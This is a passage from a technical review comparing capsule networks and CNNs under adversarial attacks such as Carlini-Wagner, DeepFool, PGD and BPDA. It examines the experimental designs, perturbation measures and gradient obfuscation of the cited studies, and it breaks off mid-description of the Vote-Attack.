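| GTSRB | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 89.2% |

Marchisio and colleagues take the slightly higher accuracy of DeepCaps as a further sign that it is more robust. The differences are 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points, or 2, 7 and 12 images out of 500. For CIFAR-10 the sampling error of such a difference is about 2 points, so chance could explain all three. An attack that minimizes the perturbation also tends to stop just past the decision boundary of the network it was made for, so another network with a different boundary may well still classify the image correctly.

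*RobCaps* also tests the networks on rotated, shifted and zoomed images. If DeepCaps resisted attacks because it represents geometry better, it should also do better on these images. On CIFAR-10 it did, classifying 78.7% correctly against 75.8% for ResNet20. On traffic signs, ResNet20 led by 89.8% to 81.1%, although DeepCaps was far more robust to PGD on the same dataset. Evidently, a network that resists attacks better does not always handle geometric changes better. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the robustness to the way capsules learn features layer by layer, since dynamic routing contributed little to it in their routing experiments.

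### Claims from 2025

Newer capsule networks are also claimed to be robust, though the tests behind these claims measure somewhat different things. *MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes features from a ResNet-style CNN at three resolutions, cuts each feature map into patches and turns each patch into one capsule. Its routing weights capsules by their agreement across resolutions. A capsule from a coarse map covers the same region as a group of capsules from a finer one, and the best match between its vote and the group's votes sets its weight. The routing takes a single pass.

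Hu and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and ten-step BIM. The large version, with 10.9 million parameters, kept high accuracy as ε increased. The small version, with 344,000 parameters, lost accuracy once ε exceeded 0.01 and then became less accurate than the original 2017 capsule network. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small version's limited number of parameters. Both versions route by agreement across resolutions, so this routing alone evidently did not protect the small one.

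The only other network in the test was the 2017 design, which in this test classified 74.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 92.9% for the large version, so the large network started 18 points ahead before any attack. The comparison included no CNN, so it shows only that one capsule network withstood these two attacks better than another. It does not establish whether the same ResNet-style layers with an ordinary classifier on top would have done as well. Hahn and colleagues had included that kind of control six years earlier.

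*CapsFake* (Nguyen, Khan and Khalil, 2025) uses capsules to detect photographs that someone has altered by typing an instruction into an image generator, for instance to change a person's clothes or remove an object. Lower-level capsules represent visual features, a text description and the image's frequency spectrum. Routing combines them into two higher-level capsules, one for real images and one for manipulated ones. The researchers hope that a local edit will disrupt the agreement between the three sources.

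Nguyen and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who uses FGSM or PGD, and a black-box attacker, who makes adversarial examples for other well-known deepfake detectors and hopes that they transfer. Nguyen and colleagues report detection rates above 96% under adversarial attack and a recall of up to 100%. Recall, the share of manipulated images that the detector flags, suits this threat because a forger wants a fake to pass as real. But a detector that flagged every image would also reach 100% recall, so recall means little without the false alarm rate.

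Deciding whether an image is real or manipulated from three sources of information also differs from recognizing a digit or a traffic sign from pixels alone. An attacker who changes pixels may leave the text description largely intact, so a detector that relies on the description could stay correct with or without capsules. Similarly, attacks transferred from image-only detectors may fail on CapsFake because it also uses other information.

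## The case that capsule networks are fooled as easily

Most of the tests that favour capsule networks capped the size of the attacker's change to the input and used a gradient-sign method such as FGSM or PGD. In a 2019 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Michels and colleagues at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf instead measured how large a change was needed to fool capsule networks and CNNs. They concluded that sufficiently sophisticated attacks fool capsule networks as easily as they fool CNNs. Their paper is the main evidence on this side of the dispute.

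### Networks of equal accuracy

Michels and colleagues trained one CNN and one capsule network on each of four datasets and aimed for nearly equal accuracy on clean images, so that neither network started with an advantage. Because capsule networks are hard to train, they chose a different capsule design for almost every dataset.

| Dataset | CNN accuracy | Capsule network accuracy | Capsule design |
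|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.39% | 99.40% | The three-layer design of 2017, with 64 filters instead of 256 in the first layer |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.90% | 92.65% | Two convolutional layers with 32 small filters each, then two capsule layers |
| SVHN | 92.57% | 92.35% | The same layout with 64 and 256 larger filters |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.22% | 88.21% | A modified DCNet, an existing design, with three convolutional capsule layers |

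The largest difference in accuracy is 0.25 percentage points. Michels and colleagues acknowledge that none of the networks had state-of-the-art accuracy, but they needed networks with similar accuracy more than they needed high accuracy. The CNNs used batch normalization and dropout, which switches off random units during training. All the capsule networks used dynamic routing, the margin loss and a reconstruction network. The CIFAR-10 capsule network also had a "none-of-the-above" capsule, to which routing can send votes that fit no class, such as those from a busy background.

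They then ran four attacks: Carlini-Wagner, the boundary attack, DeepFool and universal perturbations. For Carlini-Wagner, the only targeted attack, they picked a wrong class at random as the target for each image. For the universal perturbations, they split each test set into ten parts and computed ten perturbations on each part. None of the attacks limited the size of the perturbation, so the first three always produced an adversarial example.

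### The size of the perturbations

The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations, so a larger number counts as more robust.

| Attack | Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | CNN | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| | Capsule network | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Boundary | CNN | 3.07 | 1.24 | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| | Capsule network | 3.26 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
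| DeepFool | CNN | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| | Capsule network | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Universal | CNN | 6.71 | 2.61 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| | Capsule network | 11.45 | 5.31 | 8.59 | 2.70 |

The two networks should be compared under the same attack and on the same dataset, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 images differ in size. Spread evenly over the image, the capsule network's perturbation of 1.82 on MNIST would change each pixel by about 17 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. Its perturbation of 0.23 on CIFAR-10 would change each color value by about one step.

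Fooling the capsule network took a larger perturbation than fooling the CNN in nine of the sixteen comparisons and a smaller one in the other seven. On MNIST, the capsule network was harder to fool with all four attacks. On CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks fooled it with perturbations 30% to 48% smaller than those for the CNN. It was harder to fool than the CNN with universal perturbations on every dataset and with DeepFool on three, but with Carlini-Wagner and the boundary attack only on MNIST.

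Michels and colleagues say their main result is that the Carlini-Wagner attack finds smaller perturbations for capsule networks. The capsule network's perturbations were 38% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 10% smaller on SVHN, but 30% larger on MNIST. Fashion-MNIST was effectively a tie, at 0.50 against 0.51. The result therefore depends on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Carlini-Wagner is more trustworthy than DeepFool here. Any image that fools a network into a chosen wrong class also counts as an untargeted success, so the shortest untargeted perturbation can never be longer than the shortest targeted one. On the CNNs, the untargeted DeepFool did find shorter perturbations than the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. On the capsule networks, it found longer ones for three of the four datasets, for example 0.80 against 0.60 on SVHN. DeepFool must have missed many shorter perturbations in those three cases, so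 its figures overstate how robust the capsule networks are. Its linear approximation may be poorly suited to routing and squashing.

However, the same table can be read in favour of capsules. An attacker can choose whichever attack works best on each network. The smallest average perturbations are then 1.07, 0.31, 0.41 and 0.23 for the CNNs, all from DeepFool, and 1.82, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.16 for the capsule networks. Fooling the capsule networks therefore takes perturbations 46% to 70% larger on three datasets and 30% smaller on CIFAR-10. This comparison probably overstates the capsule networks' robustness, because three of their four figures come from the targeted attack, which has the harder task. An untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on both networks would have been a fairer comparison, but Michels and colleagues did not run one.

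The two networks rank in the same order under the boundary attack as under Carlini-Wagner on every dataset. The boundary attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot explain its results. But its average perturbation was 1.8 to 6 times as long as the shortest average that another attack achieved on the same network. It evidently stopped far from the nearest adversarial examples, and usually further on the CNN than on the capsule network. Some of the CNN's lead under this attack may therefore be due to a less successful search there.

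The Carlini-Wagner figures also have a smaller problem. Michels and colleagues set the confidence margin κ to 1 for both types of network, which compute their logits differently. In a CNN, a lead of 1 means that the target's probability is 2.7 times the strongest rival's. In their capsule networks, it means that the odds F/(1 − F), computed from the target capsule's length F, are 7.4 times the rival's, as with lengths of 0.73 and 0.27. One margin may be harder to reach than the other, which is another reason to ignore a difference as small as 0.01.

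### Transfer between the two types of network

Michels and colleagues also tested each network's adversarial examples on the other. The table lists the fooling rates according to the network that received the examples.

| Attack | Examples from → tried on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Capsule network → CNN | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| | CNN → capsule network | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
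| Boundary | Capsule network → CNN | 8.8% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| | CNN → capsule network | 14.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% | 26.1% |
| DeepFool | Capsule network → CNN | 4.3% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 11.8% |
| | CNN → capsule network | 0.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| Universal | Capsule network → CNN | 4.9% | 20.4% | 35.0% | 25.9% |
| | CNN → capsule network | 38.2% | 25.7% | 53.4% | 47.2% |

Michels and colleagues label the numbers for universal perturbations as accuracies in the paper's caption but as fooling rates on their workshop poster. Only "fooling rates" fits their remark that the CNN's universal perturbations work well on the capsule network.

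The rates for the other three attacks are mostly low, and some may not reflect transfer. Both networks misclassify about 11.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and the paper doesn't mention removing these images before the transfer test. The CNN's 11.8% under DeepFool could be entirely ordinary errors. Carlini-Wagner examples rarely transferred in either direction, partly because Michels and colleagues counted a success only if the second network output the chosen target class.

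The universal perturbations made on the CNN, however, fooled the capsule network more often than those made on the capsule network fooled the CNN. This held on all four datasets, although the CNN's perturbations were shorter. On SVHN, a perturbation of average length 2.46, computed without any knowledge of the capsule network, made it misclassify 53.4% of the test images. When Michels and colleagues used the capsule network's own gradients, they needed a length of 8.59 to push its accuracy below 50%. The white-box attack thus did much worse than a perturbation made on another network, so 8.59 is a poor measure of the capsule network's robustness.

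The result on CIFAR-10 is nearly the same. The perturbations made to fool the CNN had a length of 2.45 and also fooled the capsule network on 47.2% of images, while those made to fool the capsule network had a length of 2.70. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the CNN's perturbations fooled the capsule network on well under half of the images, so some of its apparent advantage on those datasets may be real.

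In the other direction, the capsule network's perturbations for MNIST fooled the CNN on only 4.9% of images, even though they were larger than the CNN's own. Their average length was 11.45, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 41% of the range from black to white, while the CNN's own perturbations halved its accuracy at a length of 6.71.

Michels and colleagues then plotted the universal perturbations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and keeps close neighbours close where possible. The perturbations formed two separate clusters, one for each network, even when they were computed from the same part of the test set. They infer that the two kinds of perturbation are inherently different. t-SNE could also separate perturbations that differ only in length, but the MNIST transfer result makes that explanation unlikely. If the capsule network's perturbations were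 just longer versions of the CNN's, they should have fooled the CNN easily.

So a capsule network and a CNN can be similarly vulnerable overall but have different weak points. An attacker who has only a CNN to practise on can still fool the capsule network, as in the 53.4% result on SVHN.

### How much the results support

The claim that capsule networks are more robust in general is false if a fair comparison shows a capsule network to be clearly less robust. The CIFAR-10 result is close to such a comparison, because the two networks had practically the same accuracy and three different attacks needed much smaller changes to fool the capsule network. Michels and colleagues therefore have good evidence for writing that capsule networks "are not in general more robust to white-box attacks".

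The table does not fully support their other conclusion, that sophisticated attacks fool capsule networks "as easily" as CNNs. On MNIST, the capsule network did better under every attack. The results don't show that capsule networks are worse either, because the ranking changes with both the attack and the dataset. Michels and colleagues themselves say, more cautiously, that it is hard to decide which type is more prone to attack.

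The experiment also cannot show whether the reversal between the two datasets came from the images or the network, because the capsule network for CIFAR-10 differed from the one for MNIST in depth, layout and routing. Michels and colleagues averaged over only 500 or 1,000 images per attack and reported neither the spread of the lengths nor any variation between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They used no adversarial training, so their results don't show how hardened networks would perform. They also did not test EM routing, which Hinton and colleagues used in their positive 2018 result. That result concerned accuracy at a fixed FGSM budget on photographs of toys, so both findings can be correct.

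Later papers cite the finding by Michels and colleagues in a weaker and a stronger form. In July 2019, Qin, Frosst and colleagues, in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, wrote that capsule networks had proved more robust to simple attacks but that Michels and colleagues had shown this "is not the case for all attacks". Their co-authors included Sabour and Hinton, who had helped to make the original robustness claim. A revised version of *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (2018) repeats the stronger form, that adversarial attacks fool capsule networks as easily as they fool CNNs. The weaker form matches the data better. Newer work has done little to settle the matter; Hu and colleagues, in 2025, used none of these four attacks.

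### The 2021 paper whose title seems to settle it

Despite its title, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* includes no adversarial attacks, and neither does its supplement. Gu and colleagues explain that the arms race between attacks and defences makes it difficult to reach a solid conclusion about adversarial robustness, so they examined three other advantages that Sabour and colleagues had claimed for capsules in 2017.

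The first was robustness to affine transformations. Gu and colleagues built a simple CNN from the same two convolutional layers as the capsule network, followed by global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, and an output layer. They trained it on ordinary digits until its accuracy reached about 99.2%, the same as the capsule network's. It then classified 94.1% of transformed digits correctly, compared with 79% for the capsule network. The CNN in Sabour and colleagues' original comparison, which reached only 66%, lacked this kind of pooling.

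On the second test, which used overlapping pairs of digits, the simple CNN did significantly worse than the capsule network because averaging discards the information needed to tell the digits apart. Gu and colleagues instead used a CNN with fully connected layers and large filters, which classified 97.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network.

The third test measured how compactly a network represents a property such as rotation. Gu and colleagues rotated an image by various angles and measured how much each number in the network's output vector changed. The score is high if a few numbers account for most of the change and low if the change is spread over all of them. A CNN with squashing and a reconstruction network scored 0.0325 for rotation, about ten times the capsule network's 0.0031. Gu and colleagues describe this CNN as equivalent to a capsule network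 without routing, so the result is evidence more against routing than against capsules.

Gu and colleagues show that for each of the three properties, some CNN does better than the 2017 capsule network, though they acknowledge that no single CNN won all three comparisons. In a study of the capsule network's components, they also found that dynamic routing can harm robustness to affine transformations. These results don't establish what happens under attack, when someone chooses a change to the input to make a particular network fail.

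Jindong Gu, the paper's first author, did test adversarial attacks in other work, and the capsule networks were more robust than the CNNs. In *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition*, Gu and Tresp (2020) followed the set-up of Hahn and colleagues to test two CNNs and three capsule networks built on ResNet-20. They added their own capsule network, which replaces routing with graph pooling. It links capsules of the same type according to their distance in the image and combines them using learned attention weights. They attacked only images that each network had classified correctly, using FGSM and Carlini-Wagner with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

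Overall, the capsule networks withstood the attacks better than the CNNs. The Carlini-Wagner attack, at a budget of 0.05, could change all of the CNNs' predictions. The new design, which has no routing, was the hardest to fool. Gu and Tresp suggest that its attention weights filter out some of the noisy features.

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu and colleagues again found a capsule network more accurate than a CNN with the same convolutional layers, even under an attack they designed for capsules. They still declined to call capsule networks more robust, because theirs had more parameters than the CNN and they expected stronger attacks to lower the capsule network's accuracy further.

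## Why the two sides' results differ across datasets and models

The results conflict most directly on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Michels and colleagues needed a smaller average perturbation to fool their capsule network (0.23) than their CNN (0.37). In *RobCaps*, Marchisio and colleagues needed a larger one for DeepCaps (0.34) than for a plain CNN with the same layout (0.23) or ResNet20 (0.12). On MNIST, both groups found capsule networks harder to fool with this attack.

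In both papers, MNIST results predict CIFAR-10 results poorly. Michels and colleagues' ranking reverses between the two datasets under the Carlini-Wagner attack, as does Marchisio and colleagues' ranking of DeepCaps and ResNet20 under PGD.

Although both papers name the same attack and dataset, the tests had little else in common:

| CIFAR-10 test | Michels and colleagues | Marchisio and colleagues |
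|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | Modified DCNet | DeepCaps |
| CNNs | One, layout not described | ResNet20 and a plain CNN shaped like DeepCaps |
| Clean accuracy | 88.2% for both networks | 91.5% to 91.7% |
| Image size | 32 × 32, no resizing reported | 64 × 64 |
| Attack iterations | Not given | 5 |
| Confidence margin | 1, on logits | 0.5, scale not stated |
| Images attacked | 500 | 500 |

### The networks

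Clean accuracy does not explain the conflict, because it is nearly equal across the networks within each study. Differences in network size may explain it better. Marchisio and colleagues write that their CNN has a similar number of parameters to the capsule network. *Capsule Networks Robustness against Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations*, De Marco's 2019/2020 master's thesis, reports many of the same experiments and gives the actual counts. On CIFAR-10, DeepCaps has 13.4 million parameters, the plain CNN 7.6 million and ResNet20 0.28 million. DeepCaps is almost twice as large as the plain CNN and nearly 50 times as large as ResNet20.

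On all three datasets, the more parameters a network had, the larger the distortion the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool it. Size may not be the cause. On MNIST, the plain CNN needed practically the same distortion as ResNet20, the smallest network, despite having 27 times as many parameters. But every capsule network in the study was larger than every CNN, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of capsules from the effect of size. Michels and colleagues give no parameter counts, so it is unclear whether size favoured their CNN.

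The choice of CNN matters at least as much. In *RobCaps*, the plain CNN needed 1.9 times as much distortion as ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, under the same attack and with almost the same clean accuracy. That gap is wider than those between DeepCaps and the plain CNN (1.5 times) and between Michels and colleagues' CNN and their capsule network (1.6 times). A capsule network could therefore appear more or less robust than a CNN depending on which CNN the researchers picked. Gu and colleagues had already shown a similar effect with affine transformations, where they reversed the original ranking by using a CNN with a different final stage.

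Even the plain CNN matches DeepCaps only in layout. It lacks all five features that Gu and colleagues say distinguish a capsule network from an ordinary CNN, including the transformation matrices and the reconstruction loss.

Capsule network design is also a plausible cause, and neither paper tested the other's design. When Marchisio and colleagues replaced the routing in the last layer of DeepCaps with self-routing, its distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.34 to 0.52, a larger change than the gap between DeepCaps and the plain CNN. But design cannot explain every reversal, because DeepCaps, with essentially the same architecture, did worse than ResNet20 under PGD on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10.

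### Iterations and confidence margins

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of the constant c for each image and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value. They note that 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the optimum. Marchisio and colleagues allowed 5 iterations on CIFAR-10.

They reason that a more robust network takes more iterations to fool, and that more iterations mean a larger distance from the original image. This is true while the search is moving towards the decision boundary, but once it has crossed, further iterations should shorten the perturbation. A five-step attack may therefore measure where the search first crosses the boundary, while a long attack measures how close the boundary is, so the two could rank networks differently.

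*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) describes a related effect on a digit classifier hardened by adversarial training. The attack needed more iterations where gradients were close to zero, so the classifier's accuracy appeared to fall more slowly than it should have. A simple precaution is to use enough iterations that adding more no longer lowers the distortion. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020), which is not about capsules, did this in its Carlini-Wagner attack with 10 search steps and 500 iterations.

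The confidence margin in *RobCaps* may have favoured capsules. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to raise the target class's confidence 0.5 above that of the true class, and De Marco reports the same rule for GTSRB. Neither text gives the scale on which confidence was measured. If the rule applied to each network's raw outputs, the target logit in a CNN had to lead by 0.5, which makes the target 1.65 times as probable as the true class, for example 62% against 38%. In a capsule network, the target capsule's length had to exceed the true capsule's by 0.5, for example 0.75 against 0.25. The attacker would then have had to push the capsule network much further past the decision boundary, and the extra distance would have counted as robustness.

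The results fit this suspicion but do not prove it. Fooling DeepCaps took 1.3 times as much distortion as fooling the plain CNN on MNIST, where the attack had no such margin, compared with 2.0 times on GTSRB and 1.5 times on CIFAR-10. Michels and colleagues' margin was probably also stricter for the capsule network, yet smaller perturbations fooled it on CIFAR-10. Unequal margins could therefore explain the result in favour of capsules more easily than the result against them.

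### Why distances at different image sizes cannot be compared

Suppose that enlarging an image from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels, as in *RobCaps*, copies each pixel into a block of four. Every change to the small image then appears four times in the large one, and the L2 length of the perturbation doubles:

$$\|\delta_{64}\|_2 = \sqrt{4\sum_i \delta_i^2} = 2\,\|\delta_{32}\|_2$$

The conversion doubles the distance from 0.23 to 0.46, although the picture looks the same. DeepCaps, at 0.34, therefore looks more robust than Michels and colleagues' capsule network before the conversion and less robust after it.

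The conversion is also unreliable, because an attacker who works on the large image can change the four copies of a pixel separately and may find a perturbation smaller than the doubled one. The 0.46 is therefore only an upper limit, and the true figure could be below 0.34, so the published numbers do not show which of the two capsule networks is more robust.

This problem affects only comparisons between the papers, since all the networks in *RobCaps* received enlarged images. Enlargement could still have changed the ranking by affecting some networks more than others. For example, a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of an enlarged object. Neither paper tested the same network at both sizes. The MNIST figures have a milder version of this problem because Marchisio and colleagues used 40 × 40 images instead of the usual 28 × 28. L2 lengths remain comparable if the extra pixels are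 a black border, but grow by a factor of about 1.4 if the digit was stretched.

Rounding could also affect the results at distances this small, because image files store only whole-number values. Carlini and Wagner warn that attacks that make very small changes must account for rounding, and they rounded their adversarial images before counting successes. Neither capsule paper mentions doing so. If ResNet20's average perturbation were spread evenly, it would change each value by only 0.3 of a step, and rounding would remove it completely. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding would leave some of the change, but it might still undo some of the reported successes.

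### Perturbation budgets

*RobCaps* reports its main PGD result on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows 8/255, about six times as much. Hahn and colleagues attacked their networks with a budget of 0.1, twenty times that in *RobCaps*, but used FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD.

A large attack budget can hide differences between networks because all of them fail. At 8/255, for example, the final classifiers in *CÆNL* (2026) got at most one of 5,000 attacked images right. That paper studied active learning, in which the training procedure selects the images to label. A very small budget can reveal differences, but the network that does best may not stay ahead as the budget grows. De Marco's curves for CIFAR-10 stop at 0.01, a third of the usual budget.

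Another thesis from the same collaboration, Caramia's *Adversarial Attacks for Convolutional Neural Networks and Capsule Networks* (2020/2021), compared DeepCaps with ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet20, on chest X-rays and satellite photographs. One set of X-rays had been digitally enhanced. DeepCaps was more robust at small perturbation budgets and ResNet50 at larger ones. The table gives the L∞ budget at which the ranking reversed.

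| Attack | Chest X-rays | Enhanced X-rays | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.013 | 0.015 | not reported |
| BIM | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| PGD | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| BIM with momentum | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

All of these budgets lie between the 0.005 used in *RobCaps* and the usual 8/255 (about 0.031), so testing the same pair of networks at those two budgets would have produced opposite rankings for robustness.

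Part of DeepCaps' early lead comes from its clean accuracy, which was 82.2% on the satellite images against 75.2% for ResNet50. But on the enhanced X-rays, the two started only half a percentage point apart and the curves still crossed. The exact crossing points are uncertain because the robust accuracies in Caramia's tables for these datasets are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests samples of about 200 images.

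Rankings of other networks also change with the attack budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked existing defences at different budgets using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, all ten models moved by at least two places under L∞. The paper recommends reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget.

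An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation also gives the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, with little extra computation. If $d(x)$ is the length of the perturbation found for image $x$, the robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \epsilon$, where $d(x) = 0$ for images the network already misclassifies. Michels et al. and Marchisio et al. each computed such distances for 500 images per network but published only the averages.

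The attacks must also use the same norm for their results to be comparable. Caramia reports that under PGD with ε = 0.03, DeepCaps had 2.5% accuracy on satellite images with the L∞ norm and 78.5% with L2, and concludes that L∞ makes the attack stronger. But on a 64 × 64 colour image, that L∞ budget allows perturbations whose L2 norm is about 110 times the L2 budget.

### Small samples and misleading averages

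On GTSRB, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled DeepCaps on 98.8% of 500 images and both CNNs on 100%. Marchisio and colleagues count the lower rate as a sign of robustness, though they call the difference of six images small. If the two rates were equal, a split of six failed attacks to none would occur about 3% of the time, so chance is not the most likely explanation. However, a search of more than five iterations might have eliminated the difference.

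Average distortion has a different weakness. When it is calculated over successful attacks only, it can fall as the task gets harder, because the images that are hard to attack drop out of the average. Carlini and Wagner calculated it this way when they compared several loss functions on MNIST. With one of the weaker loss functions, the attack succeeded on 80% of images when it aimed for the easiest wrong class, 44% for a random one and 18% for the hardest, and the average distortion fell from 4.55 to 3.22 and then 2.93. With the loss function they finally chose, every attack succeeded, and the average rose from 1.94 to 3.47 and then 6.03.

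Marchisio and colleagues do not say how they treated failed attacks when computing the average distance. If they left failures out, the average is biased in the same way, understating the robustness of a network that often resists the attack. If they counted each failure as a distance of zero, the value for an unchanged image, the average understates robustness even more.

In their results for DeepCaps variants on GTSRB, for example, the attack failed on 228 of 500 images with self-routing and on only 6 with the original. Yet self-routing looks worse by average distortion, at 1.02 compared with 1.16 for the original. (A third variant's fooling rate, 84.11%, is not a whole number of images out of 500, so either its sample size was different or the figure is wrong.) A median or a full curve would avoid most of this problem, because an image that resists the attack can be counted as needing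 more than the largest distortion tested.

Neither problem explains the conflict on CIFAR-10. Every Carlini-Wagner attack in the two main comparisons succeeded there, so failed attacks did not distort the averages. The choice of images probably does not explain the conflict either. The gap between the capsule network and the CNN (the plain CNN in *RobCaps*) is six to seven standard errors in both papers, assuming that the standard deviation of the distances, which neither paper reports, is about as large as their mean. Variation between training runs could matter more.

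### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The networks should have the same input size and early layers, and their parameter counts and clean accuracy should match as closely as possible. Each comparison needs several training runs per network and more than one CNN, since two CNNs of equal accuracy can differ in robustness by a factor of nearly two. The attacks should use the same images for every network, chosen so that all the networks classify them correctly, as *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* did with 1,000 images per dataset. The criterion for a successful attack should be equally hard to meet for capsule lengths and CNN logits, which is easiest to arrange by requiring no confidence margin. The attack should run until more iterations stop helping, and the results should be plotted against the perturbation budget in a stated norm.

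No comparison of capsule networks with CNNs found so far does all of this. Hahn and colleagues came closest in their choice of networks, but tested them only with FGSM at a single budget. Gu and Tresp added Carlini-Wagner and a range of budgets, but the smallest was 0.01, which is above the budget at which *RobCaps* found its large gap. Michels and colleagues used only one CNN per dataset and did not control for size, and *RobCaps* used a very short Carlini-Wagner search.

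A fairly small experiment could resolve the disagreement on CIFAR-10. Researchers would train the modified DCNet, DeepCaps and the three CNNs several times each on images of the same size, then run the same attack on all of them until it converged. If DeepCaps were more robust than all three CNNs and DCNet were less robust, the capsule design would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If both capsule networks were more robust than ResNet20 but less robust than Michels and colleagues' CNN, the choice of baseline would explain it.

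## Whether the attacks were strong enough

An attack can run until it converges and still miss nearby adversarial examples, because the gradient it follows may be a poor guide. The network's measured robust accuracy is then high only because the search failed. This problem is called gradient obfuscation, in which the model's gradients are useless to an attacker but the adversarial examples remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks, but none provided a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the threat models that the designers had chosen.

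### How a gradient can mislead

Some of these defences contain an operation, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed on one run is wrong for the next. Others pass the image through a long loop of computation, in which gradients can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

Thermometer encoding is an example of rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The designers' attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which keeps the encoding when computing the network's output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Accuracy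 fell to 0% at the same budget. BPDA is directly relevant to at least one capsule defence, since *Towards Robust Stacked Capsule Autoencoder with Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2022) cites a paper that combines capsule networks with thermometer encoding.

PixelDefend, another of the nine defences, resembles a capsule network more closely because it contains a loop. It uses a generative model to clean up the image before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They dismissed attacks that use gradients through the whole system because those gradients vanish in the loop and take a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to cut the accuracy to 9%.

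Nobody designed capsule networks to hide their gradients, but a network's structure can have that effect by accident. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, which they say may not cover every case:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
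- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

### Where a capsule network could mislead an attacker

Dynamic routing is also a loop, but it has only three rounds, so vanishing gradients may not be the main difficulty. The coupling coefficients could matter more. Suppose routing has raised a primary capsule's score for the right class to 3, while its scores for the nine wrong classes are still 0. The softmax then gives the right class a weight of e³/(e³ + 9), or about 0.69, and each wrong class about 0.034. Every class had a weight of 0.1 before routing, so the part of the gradient that passes through a vote for a wrong class has shrunk to about a third of its earlier size. Changing that vote slightly seems to achieve little, although changing many such votes together could shift the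 weights and change the prediction.

The squashing function adds a second distortion. It turns a weighted sum of length s into an output of length s²/(1 + s²). The margin loss's targets of 0.9 for the right class and 0.1 for the others therefore correspond to s = 3 and s = 1/3. The curve is nearly flat at the upper end, where raising s from 3 to 4 lifts the output from 0.90 to 0.94.

How much this matters depends on how the attacker converts lengths into logits. The logarithm that Gu and colleagues use gives

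$$Z = \ln\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

A 1% change in s then changes Z by about 0.01 × 2/(1 + s²). That is 0.002 for the right class at s = 3 and 0.018 for a wrong class at s = 1/3. The wrong class's logit is nine times as sensitive, so the gradient contains little information about how to weaken the right class. The arctanh conversion that Michels and colleagues use for a capsule of length F cancels the squashing exactly:

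$$Z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{1}{2}\ln s^2 = \ln s$$

A 1% change in s now changes every logit by 0.01. FGSM and the L∞ version of PGD do not depend on the overall size of the gradient, but the relative contribution of each class to the gradient can still determine whether they lighten or darken a pixel. Neither paper compares the two conversions, so it is unclear how much the choice affects an attack.

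### The Vote-Attack

Gu and colleagues built an attack that avoids the routing loop. They compared it with what they call Caps-Attack, an ordinary attack on the lengths of the output capsules. Their Vote-Attack works as follows:

1. Run the network on the current image as far as the votes.
2. For each class, take the plain average of its votes.
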